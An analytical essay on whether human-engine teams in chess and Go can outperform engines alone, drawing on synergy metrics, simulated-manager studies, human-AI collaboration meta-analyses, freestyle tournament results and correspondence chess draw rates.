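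Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to find its way through small mazes and then moved the openings in the walls. The network kept directing the search to the old openings, and because each failed attempt lowered a move's average value only slightly, the search could spend much of its time trying moves that a wall now blocked. The program did nearly as well as possible, even with little search, once it followed its current best estimate without an exploration bonus, kept its search tree between moves and stopped revisiting the same square on a path. Go and chess are much larger, so these results may not carry over to them.

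We can infer little from these failures about how often an engine goes wrong in ordinary games. Go players had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse their games for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before. They also tried four simple attacks that need no training: playing random moves, playing near the edge, filling the board in a spiral and mirroring the opponent's moves. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of the four worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move. The adversary that found the ring was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and played all its training games against KataGo.

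## When could a human partner improve on an engine?

In a human-engine team, also called a centaur, a human consults an engine and makes the final decision. Engines make mistakes, and people can see some of them, but several further steps are needed to conclude that the team is stronger than the engine alone. Most of those steps have nothing to do with how much of the tree the engine searches.

### Augmentation and synergy

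Ciancarini and Pareschi compare three scores: the human's alone, P(H), the engine's alone, P(A), and the team's, P(H+A). They use them to define two differences:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Here max{P(H), P(A)} is the better of the two individual scores. Suppose a grandmaster would score 0.02 per game against a strong opponent, an engine 0.50, and the two together 0.45. Augmentation is then +0.43 because the grandmaster scores far better with the engine's help, but synergy is −0.05 because the engine would score better alone.

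In chess and Go, the engine is now almost always the stronger partner, so synergy is the team's score minus the engine's. Anyone who copies most of the engine's moves will play much better than they would alone, so augmentation does not show that the human contributed anything.

A team can always avoid negative synergy by playing the engine's move every time, as long as the human doesn't waste time on the clock. It then plays exactly as well as the engine. A team that sometimes overrules the engine has no such guarantee and may do worse than the engine alone.

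It is hard to guarantee anything about a decision that uses both partners' judgment. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies yes-or-no questions, such as whether one move is better than another. Each partner answers with a calibrated probability, meaning that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases where that partner says 80%. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or following the more confident partner.

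Peng and colleagues proved that unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, in some situations it is less accurate than either partner. The one exception is that the rule can safely let a calibrated partner overrule the other when that partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because such a prediction is always right. The theorem describes the worst case and does not imply that combining judgments usually fails. A team can also do better if it has learned from past cases when to trust each partner.

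### What the argument from incomplete search has to show

The argument that a human can improve on an engine because the engine cannot search everything depends on four claims:

1. The engine examines only part of the tree, so it may choose a wrong move.
2. A human can see some of the engine's mistakes.
3. The human can tell these mistakes from good moves that merely look wrong.
4. The human's time helps more than the same amount of extra machine time would.

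An engine that cannot search everything may make mistakes, but incomplete search does not prove that it does. For example, a program can play Nim perfectly by following the binary rule, without searching every line of play. The evidence that engines do make mistakes comes from other sources, such as the pairs of games that Stockfish 18 and 19 lost to each other.

A human partner is useful only if the human's mistakes differ from the engine's, so that one can be right where the other is wrong. The engine's incomplete search is not by itself a reason to trust the human over it, because the human searches far less. De Groot's chess master considered a few dozen positions for a move, while modern engines examine millions.

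Good evidence shows that people can see some engine mistakes, such as misjudging Penrose's fortress in chess or leaving a ring of stones undefended in Go. But Penrose's position is a composed puzzle, and the adversary program that exploited the Go mistake steered its games towards it. No human is known to have exploited that mistake before the program did, and recognising a mistake after somebody has pointed it out is much easier than noticing it during a game.

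None of this shows that a human can tell the engine's real mistakes from moves that only look strange. How reliable the human has to be depends on what is at stake.

### When an overrule pays

Suppose that a correct overrule raises the team's expected score by g and a wrong one lowers it by l. If the human is right with probability p, the average change is

p · g − (1 − p) · l.

This is greater than zero when

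p > l / (g + l).

A strong engine's mistakes tend to be small, while a human who wrongly overrules it may make a much larger one. If a correct overrule gains g = 0.02 points and a wrong one loses l = 0.10 points, the human has to be right with a probability above 0.10 / 0.12, or 83%. That is more than five correct overrules for every wrong one, excluding overrules that don't affect the result.

| Gain from a correct overrule | Loss from a wrong overrule | Break-even probability |
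|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |

A human partner has most to offer in cases like the one in the last row. In Penrose's position, capturing a rook turns a draw into a loss, so preventing the capture gains half a point against good play. A human who understands the fortress can also prove that it holds, which gives the certainty that Peng and colleagues' exception requires.

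In the second row, the more ordinary case, even a very good judge gains little. A human who overrules the engine twice per game and is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.008 points per overrule, or 0.016 per game. For a team that would otherwise score 0.5, that adds about 11 Elo points. If the human is right only 70% of the time, the same two overrules lower the team's rating by about 22 Elo points.

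A human overruling an engine will struggle to be right 83% of the time because the engine is so rarely wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engine makes a real mistake in one of every 200 moves, and that the human notices half of these mistakes and wrongly objects to 1% of the good moves. In 20,000 moves, the engine makes 100 mistakes and 19,900 good moves, so the human objects correctly 50 times and wrongly 199 times, and only about 20% of the objections are right. To reach 83%, the human would have to cut the wrong objections to ten, or about one in every 2,000 good moves.

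A stronger engine makes the human's task harder even if the human plays as well as before. If the engine made only 20 mistakes in 20,000 moves, the same human would overrule it correctly 10 times and wrongly about 200 times, so fewer than 5% of the overrules would be right. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a human in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", with many more chances to spoil the engine's choice than to improve it. They expect humans to contribute in other ways as engines improve, for example by choosing and configuring the engines.

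A human who overrules an engine only when very confident can still be wrong in most of those cases. Suppose a human makes 1,000 judgments with 95% confidence and is right in 950 of them. The engine agrees with 940 of the judgments, of which 935 are right, and disagrees with the other 60, of which 15 are right. The human's confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but the human is right only 25% of the time when the two disagree. Peng and colleagues make the general point that a probability that is calibrated on its own need not be calibrated once the other partner's prediction is known. A team that wants to know when to overrule should therefore record who was right in each disagreement, because the human's overall accuracy does not show how often the human is right when the engine disagrees.

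### Suggestions and machine time

A human can also help without overruling the engine, by suggesting moves for it to examine. An engine can run millions of simulations before it first examines a move with a very low prior or a plan that needs two unlikely moves, and a human can direct it there sooner. If the suggestion is bad, the engine's search will usually reveal that, and the team will have lost only some computing time.

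A suggestion does not help if the network misjudges the positions themselves, as in a fortress. The human then has to overrule the engine to change anything.

A team can estimate how much strength it loses when the engine is idle. In Braun's tests, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per move added 137 Elo points, or about 41 points for each doubling. At that rate, a human who leaves the engine idle for half of the available time has to add about 41 points for the team to break even. The loss is much smaller if the engine keeps searching while the human thinks, but examining the human's suggestions still takes simulations away from the engine's own candidates.

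### How much there is to gain

No player can do better than the game-theoretic value against a perfect opponent. If chess is a draw with perfect play, even a flawless team cannot average more than half a point per game against such an opponent. It can score more only if its opponent makes mistakes.

The evidence suggests but does not prove that chess is a draw. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, call the hypothesis widespread and let AlphaZero play itself under the normal rules and nine variants of them. In normal chess, White scored 54.1% in games at the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with one minute. More time per move also produced more draws in every version of the rules, as expected if the starting position is a draw and better play reaches that result more often. But AlphaZero played both sides, so a win that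 it always overlooks would not show up in these results.

*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives draw rates of up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the top engines. If an engine draws 95% of its games against an equally strong opponent and wins and loses 2.5% each, a partner who turned every loss into a draw, and changed nothing else, would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.5125, a gain of about 9 Elo points. To gain more, the team would have to win games that the engine draws, which is possible only if the opponent makes a mistake that the engine does not exploit, or if the team can provoke a mistake.

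Starting from an opening that favours one side does not raise this limit, because a player who plays it once with each colour against perfect defence can still score at most one point out of two.

Go is different because komi, the points White gets for moving second, normally includes half a point, so the two players' scores cannot be equal. Apart from rare cyclic situations that some rules leave undecided, every game has a winner, and perfect play from the empty board must win for either Black or White. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect team would win every game with one colour and lose every game with the other, for the same average score of one half.

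But a single mistake can lose more in Go. In a drawn chess position, a mistake loses at most half a point against perfect play, while in Go any mistake that changes the game-theoretic value turns a win into a loss. Two equal Go engines each lose half their games against each other, compared with 2.5% in the chess example. Whenever the losing engine had a won position at some point, it made a mistake that a partner could have corrected. Go therefore leaves more room for synergy than chess, though a human still has to find the mistake.

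### A simulated team

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested how hard it is to choose between a human's move and an engine's. In place of a human, they used Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict what people play. Their version was rated 1900, the level of a strong club player. The engine was a Leela Chess Zero network trained only through self-play. Both played without search.

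If Maia and Leela recommended the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three kinds of manager:

- The expert was Stockfish 14, which evaluated both moves and chose the one with the higher score.
- The trained manager was a small transformer that saw the position but not the recommended moves. At each disagreement in its training games, the researchers played the rest of the game out from both moves, and the manager learned whose move had led to the better result.
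- The oracle played out both moves against the actual opponent before deciding. It continued each game with the better of the two team members and then picked the move that had given the better result.

In the first team, Leela was slightly weaker than Maia. Each player and team played 1,000 games from 500 opening positions against Stockfish 11, which was limited to one ply of search.

| Player or team | Average score |
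|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with the expert, one ply | 0.48 |
| Team with the expert, best result at greater depths | 0.50 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing between Maia and Leela at random gave a score between theirs. The expert and the trained manager both did better than either engine alone, and the trained manager gained about 100 Elo points over Maia.

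Chess strength helped the expert little. At a depth of 15 plies, it would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but it could choose only between two moves, and the team never scored much above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert also chose badly for this team. It evaluates a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may choose a move that wins only if followed by precise play that neither Maia nor Leela can produce.

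Shoresh and Loewenstein could not reduce the trained manager's choices to a simple rule. They compared the positions in which it preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela on 15 features, such as material, pawn structure and the number of legal moves, and every difference was small. A deep network given only these features scored 0.47 as manager, but a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same player. In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that machines did better in tactical positions and humans in positional ones, particularly in handling pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no such clear division between Maia and Leela.

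Three further experiments paired Maia with increasingly strong Leela networks, against opponents strengthened so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. In the most evenly matched team, both the expert and the trained manager still beat Leela alone. In the other two, neither did. The oracle produced large gains in all three teams while following Maia only occasionally, which suggests that Maia's useful contributions came from a few important decisions.

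The oracle is a poor guide to what a human could achieve, because it had access to the opponent's replies in advance. Some of its gains may have come from steering the game towards the opponent's future mistakes rather than finding better moves. No real player has this information, and even a player who did could not do better than the game's value against a perfect opponent. The trained manager learned with only two partners and against one opponent, so a new team would need new training.

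No humans took part. Maia matches more than half of human moves, but it cannot calculate a line, explain its choice or learn from a disagreement, and Leela without search is much weaker than the full engine. A strong human paired with a modern engine that searches probably resembles the uneven teams more than the even one.

People may also differ from all of these managers in whom they choose to trust. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang paired eight club players, rated from 400 to 2200, with a version of Maia rated 1500. On each turn, the player decided which partner would choose a type of piece and which would choose a move with it. Nobody told the players how strong Maia was.

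The players switched roles more often in complex positions. They often let Maia choose the piece when they were unsure or had many options, because that saved effort. Players who won their games trusted Maia more, and some took its unexpected moves as a sign of deeper insight. The study had eight players and no scores for either partner alone, so it cannot show whether the pairs played better than either partner would have alone. Its results do suggest that people decide which partner to follow based partly on saving effort and on their impressions of the partner.

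### One to four moves from a stronger player

A few well-timed decisions can matter a great deal. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much a player gains from a strong engine's help on only a few moves. Both players were Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, but Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves.

| Moves the helper could replace | Random moves | Well-chosen moves |
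|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.91 |

Without help, White scored 0.51. A single well-chosen replacement was worth more than five random ones, which brought the score only to 0.585.

In one of Keren's methods for choosing when to step in, the helper estimated White's expected score after the helper's move and after the moves White was likely to play, and stepped in if the difference exceeded a threshold. With one replacement available, the best threshold was about 0.2 points, which gave an average score of 0.656. With several available, the helper used a lower threshold for the first and raised it for each later one.

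These are large gains for the weaker partner. If the helper had chosen every move, though, White would have won practically every game, so the combination was better than the weak player and worse than the helper. This is a clear case of augmentation with negative synergy. When a human works with a modern engine, however, the partner who intervenes is the weaker one. Keren's helper could find the right moments to intervene because it evaluated positions much better than the player it was correcting. A human partner would lack that advantage when trying to find the few moments where the engine is wrong.

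Keren also tried an oracle, which replayed each game, trying a replacement at each possible move, and kept the best result. It scored 1.0 because one win among the replays was enough. Shoresh and Loewenstein's oracle also chose between games it had already played out, which is another reason to read its score of 0.80 cautiously.

### Human-AI teams in other tasks

Few chess studies measure synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi found only seven that did among 84 recent lines of research on strategic reasoning in chess. Much more evidence comes from other tasks.

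*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
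|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on it. In nearly all the experiments they reviewed, the human made the final decision, as in a human-engine team.

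The average was also negative (−0.27) for tasks in which people chose among fixed options. It was slightly positive (+0.19) for tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Choosing a chess move with a modern engine means choosing among fixed options with a much stronger AI partner, so it belongs to both of the groups in which teams did worse. But the experiments vary widely, and few participants can have had the years of training that a grandmaster brings to chess.

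The same pattern holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and evaluate studies of people working with generative AI. Across 420 papers, teams did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner, with an average effect of −0.35. Teams did better relative to that partner when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause. In chess, dividing the work might mean giving the human one specific job, such as recognising fortresses, instead of a veto over every move.

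Practice may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks with no practice. Synergy averaged +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. Where the AI also explained its advice, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the uncertainty ranges for the estimates with feedback include zero and none of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback.

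A chess player gets feedback too, but the result of a game comes many moves after the player overrules the engine, and it depends on all the other moves. Players can check their disagreements with the engine afterwards, using tablebases for exact answers in the endings they cover and longer searches in other positions. But if a longer search repeats the engine's mistake, the player's correct decision will look wrong, and the player will learn to trust the engine in positions where it fails.

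## Have human-engine teams beaten engines, and do they still?

Between 2005 and 2014, human-engine teams won most of the big online chess tournaments where they faced engines playing alone, but the margins were small and the teams often had other advantages. The longest record comes from correspondence chess, where the rules let every player use engines and almost every game now ends in a draw. All of this evidence is from chess, because the humans who beat Go programs in the games described earlier had no engine help while playing.

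### Advanced Chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov called this format Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match could not show whether the humans added anything to the engines, because no engine played alone.

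Other top players occasionally tried the format. Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik drew both of their games in November 2007. According to Nickel (2008), in *Freestyle*, Anand found it hard in rapid chess to find moves that improved on the computer's. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played in many of the tournaments described below and reported on most of them.

### Two amateurs win the first freestyle tournament

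Freestyle chess allows any kind of help, including several engines, databases and other people. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes them as the largest of their kind. Entrants could also let an engine play by itself.

Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament in 2005 under the name ZackS. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, ordinary club level. In the final they beat a grandmaster working with a second strong player and computers by 2.5 to 1.5. Four days before they won, while the event was still going on, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS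 wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the two amateurs ran four engines on three ordinary computers.

The favourites had been two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the 16-processor version played without human involvement and scored 3.5 points out of 8. The 32-processor version had human help and scored 4, but its operators had installed new, untested software two days earlier. ZackS scored 6.5.

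Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The tournament is thin evidence that a human-engine team could beat a strong computer alone. ZackS won the four-game final by one net win, and its opponent was of grandmaster strength and also used computers. The main evidence about a strong computer alone is Hydra's score of 3.5 out of 8. The amateurs were also weak only at ordinary chess. Stephen told ChessBase that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, and he described their method as balancing database statistics with engine advice.

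ZackS did well in later events, but not exceptionally well. They ranked 33rd in the July 2007 freestyle ratings, with a score of 57.7% over 65 games. Three of the top five entries had played as pure engines, though none of those three had played more than 24 games.

The second half of Kasparov's conclusion has better support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, team tournaments and tournaments between engines. Once players could use engines, their strength in ordinary chess no longer predicted their success, and the relationship was sometimes negative. Some players were consistently better than others at working with an engine, but this skill was different from playing well alone. The study does not settle whether a team with a good human partner beats the engine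 alone, because some teams can be better than others even if all of them are weaker than the engine.

### Did teams always finish ahead?

Human-engine teams did not always finish ahead of pure engines, although popular accounts often claim they did. Most of the events had a main tournament open to many players, followed by a final for the best of them, and how the teams did against pure engines differed between the two stages.

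| Event | Winner of the main tournament | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS, a team | ZackS |
| 2 (spring 2006) | Vvarkey, a pure engine | Zor_champ, running Hydra |
| 3 (summer 2006) | Rajlich, a team, level on points with Intagrand, an engine player | Rajlich |
| 4 (autumn 2006) | Nebula, a pure engine in the final | Xakru, a team |
| 5 (spring 2007) | a 17-way tie | Flying Saucers, one player with engines |
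| 6 (June 2007) | Mission Control, a pure engine | Rajlich |
| 7 (September 2007) | single stage | Ibermax, a team |

Pure engines did very well in the main tournaments, but teams won nearly all the finals, probably partly because they had more time to prepare. Players in a main tournament learned who their next opponent was shortly before the game. In a final, each of the ten players played all the others, so a team could spend days looking for an opening that a particular engine handled badly.

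The second event is the clearest exception to the popular claim. Hydra's entry won the final, but it is unclear how much a human contributed, and the same entry had played without any human the year before. Vasik Rajlich, an international master, came second with his own engine, Rybka, and a copy of Rybka playing unassisted came third. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that the organisers planned to allow more than the existing 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move so that humans could play a more constructive role.

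A team won the fourth event, but the individual results are less favourable to teams. Two of the ten entries in the final, Jazzled and Nebula, let Rybka play automatically. Together they scored 9 out of 16 against the other eight entries, and they shared third place (Nickel, 2006, *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*). Nickel called the outcome a clear but lucky success for the teams, since Nebula lost its last game and would have tied for first if it had won.

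The teams in that final also had more equipment than a single engine. Xakru, two Czech players connected by Skype, used up to four computers and three different engines. Dagh Nielsen, who played as Flying Saucers and came second, borrowed a faster machine from Rajlich. He ran one copy of Rybka on the single best line and another on several alternatives. A program that compared the output of several engines might have gained some of this advantage without a human.

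The pure engines at the fourth event did worse in the large main tournament that led to the final. Nielsen estimated that they made up 30% to 50% of the field, but they took only two of the ten places in the final. This gap had closed by the sixth event. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play automatically, and that five of the ten qualifiers were mainly engine players. About 20 titled players took part, but no grandmaster qualified.

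Mission Control, a copy of Rybka on 32 processors, won that main tournament and then came sixth in the final. In its first game there, White chose a sharp opening and played a fairly new move, which took the engine out of its book of prepared moves. The engine kept playing quickly. Three moves later, White moved a bishop to c7, which worked only because of a sacrifice six moves after that. By the time the engine searched deep enough to find the sacrifice, its position was already lost, and its operator resigned at move 26.

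Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, pointed out that this was a case of a human-engine team exploiting the limit of an engine's search. But much of the team's success came from preparation, and the weakness was easy to repair. When another player tried the same opening against Mission Control later in the final, the engine chose a different move 17 and drew.

Dennis Breder, who tied for second in that final as Klosterfrau, made the decisions himself in only two of his nine games. In the other seven he relied on an engine with a strong opening book, so teams did not win all of the top four places.

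From the seventh event on, the organisers required everyone to enter moves by hand, mainly because automatic play had caused many crashes and disconnections. Players could still copy an engine's moves, but the results no longer showed who had done so.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The best head-to-head numbers come from a later tournament, a single round robin of 30 invited players with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round, players chose whether to play as a human-engine team or leave the game to an engine. Nickel (2014), the tournament director, counted the 96 games between teams and pure engines in the first 18 of 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*.

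| Team's colour | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, but the teams had White more often. If they had played White and Black equally often and kept the same scoring rate with each colour, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 31 points. With so few games, the statistical uncertainty is about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the result is consistent with either a moderate advantage for the teams or no advantage.

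Hardware also affected the results. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine called Cryptic on some of the most powerful machines in the tournament. Cryptic won 4 games against teams, lost 4 and drew 22, so the teams scored 50% against it, compared with 58% against all other engines.

Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage came mostly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they got nothing from it. He also listed their disadvantages: operating the programs takes time, people make mistakes with the mouse, and an engine left alone keeps calculating while its opponent thinks.

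A game between two teams shows how hard it was to improve on the engines even when they were wrong. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but the engines rated it as roughly equal, and he trusted them and swapped into a drawn ending. In later tests on a four-core machine, Houdini, one of the top engines of the time, took 80 minutes to suggest the check, while Stockfish took three minutes. When somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish needed about half a minute to find the winning idea, giving up a rook for an attack that succeeded some ten moves later. A partner who insisted on looking at the check could have won the game. But Günes's opponent, William Fuller, noticed the move because his own engine, Komodo, suggested it while Günes was thinking, so a different engine would have helped as much as a better human.

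*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams's team won the tournament, one point ahead of Alvin Alcala. Williams had three partners, including a specialist in opening books, while Alcala played alone. In *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, Ang (2014) imagined readers asking why anyone should care about people with computers playing on for a hundred moves in the hope that somebody's mouse slips. About 67% of all the games were draws, as were 72.5% of the games between two teams.

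In 2005, a human-engine team with a good process could beat a special-purpose machine. In 2014, Nickel wrote that it was no longer so clear what humans contributed.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so in practice every game is between two human-engine teams. Its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, and a world championship final can take more than two years.

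Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd ICCF World Championship final, played from 2020 to 2022. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes two servers that could examine nearly 100 million positions per second, and searches of five days or more for a single move. At that speed, a five-day search covers about 4×10¹³ positions, only one in 10³¹ of all legal chess positions.

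As engines improved, the decisive games disappeared.

| World championship final | Games | Draws | Share of draws | Winner's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21st (began 2005) | 105 | 72 | 69% | 7 wins, 6 draws, 1 loss |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 136 | 123 | 90% | 3 wins, 13 draws |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 88% | 2 wins, 14 draws |
| 32nd, without one player's games | 120 | 116 | 97% | 1 win, 14 draws |

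The figures for the 29th final come from the crosstable in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. In the 24th final, the winner still won six games and the runner-up five, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*.

The last row of the table leaves out Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final and drew the other three. His losses account for 13 of the tournament's 17 decisive games. Edwards tied with three other players on 9 points out of 16 and took the title on a tie-break. He won two games, against Bock and Miroslav Michalek, one of them because of a clerical error.

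The draws have continued since then. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. As of August 2025, according to the ICCF, the eleven leading players in the final of its 12th Veterans World Cup had drawn every finished game except for wins on time against one opponent. Even Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that players can rely less on known openings, does not always produce a clear winner. A correspondence Chess960 final that ended in June 2026 needed an additional tie-break, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

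### Plans beyond the engines' horizon

Edwards gives three examples of games in which he outplayed the engines of the time. In one, the engines rated castling highest because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that Black could then block the dark squares and hold a draw, as in the fortresses described earlier. He moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won.

The second game, from 2017, was against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to d3, which seems to lose a knight. In the critical line, Black traps the knight, and White then sacrifices the bishop on h7 with a winning attack. The sacrifice comes only eight plies after the move to d3, yet the engines rejected the idea for days. When Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice, they evaluated it as winning for White.

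Here the human helped with a suggestion, without overruling the engine. Edwards suspects that the programs neglected the line because it looked lost early in the analysis, which would fit the hard pruning and reduced searches described earlier. But he attributes his win partly to the weaker hardware available to Russian players.

His third example, against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, is a plan rather than a combination. The pawns were locked, and neither side had an obvious way to make progress. Edwards, playing White, wanted to provoke Black into advancing the b-pawn step by step to b3. He would then walk his king to the far corner, put both rooks on the g-file and push his g-pawn to break through on the other side.

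The engines did not help Edwards choose the plan. On move after move, they rated a dozen or so moves as equal, however long they searched. He used them to check which squares suited each piece and chose the direction himself. After more than 40 moves of manoeuvring, Black's pawn moved from b6 to b5. Edwards believed he could force it on to b4, but only by playing more than 50 further moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Black claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn on move 119.

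Nobody has proved that the original plan would have won if Black had cooperated less, and Osipov defended well against the part that Edwards carried out. When an engine rates a dozen moves equally, it may be unable to search deeply enough to tell them apart. But a perfect player would also rate them equally if the position were a draw and all of them kept it drawn.

Edwards (2023) says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that the newer engines with neural networks have changed everything. When he checked his own older games with them, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks the main hope left to humans may be to nurse small advantages through long manoeuvres in fixed pawn structures, as he tried to do against Osipov.

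### What the draws can and cannot show

One explanation for the draws is that the human partners no longer add anything. In the TalkChess discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), Peter Berger argued that losses, apart from those due to clerical errors and deaths, are the human's fault, because players try unusual openings, give their engines too little time or lose interest. Another participant, Uri Blass, described a game in which the leader of the federation's rating list lost after a move that Stockfish would not have played. He also found a qualifying group in which every game was a draw and all the players advanced.

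The other explanation is that the game's value caps the score, which hides what humans contribute. Edwards believes that humans still matter, and he wrote that "the machines are nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". He attributes the draws to the large amount of time correspondence grandmasters spend working with their engines, and he challenges anyone who thinks Stockfish on a laptop would do as well to prove it.

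The draw rate fits both explanations, because a human who adds nothing and one who prevents rare losses can produce almost the same results. The two sides also argue about different things. Berger's examples show that a human can make a team worse than its engine, but not that a careful human never makes it better. Edwards's wins show that he helped against the engines of 2017 and earlier, although his opponents also had human partners and used different hardware.

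Nickel and the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar have tried to get more information out of the draws. In November 2025, they started a 78-game tournament among 13 strong correspondence players, using Rutar's scoring system. A win scores 5 points to 0, and a draw scores 3 to 1 in favor of the side with more material, or 2 to 2 if material is equal. If some players regularly gain the extra material, they have a skill that ordinary scoring doesn't measure. But the tournament can only compare teams with each other, since no engine plays alone.

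A fair test would enter an engine without a human partner in the same tournament as the teams, with the same hardware, time and opening preparation. The preparation matters because the freestyle teams seem to have gained much of their advantage before the game started. The engine side would also need the same programs, with an automatic rule for choosing between them, so that the only difference was the human's judgement during play.

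Such a test would take a long time. Suppose that 98% of games are draws and that, in one game out of every hundred, the human partner turns a loss for the engine into a draw. This adds 0.005 points per game, or about 3.5 Elo points. In a direct match between the team and the engine, a gain that small would take about 800 games to reach twice the standard error, while a player in a world championship final plays 16. Starting each pair of games from an opening that gives one side a large advantage would shorten the test by reducing draws, but it would also remove the opening choices that many of these players consider their most important contribution.
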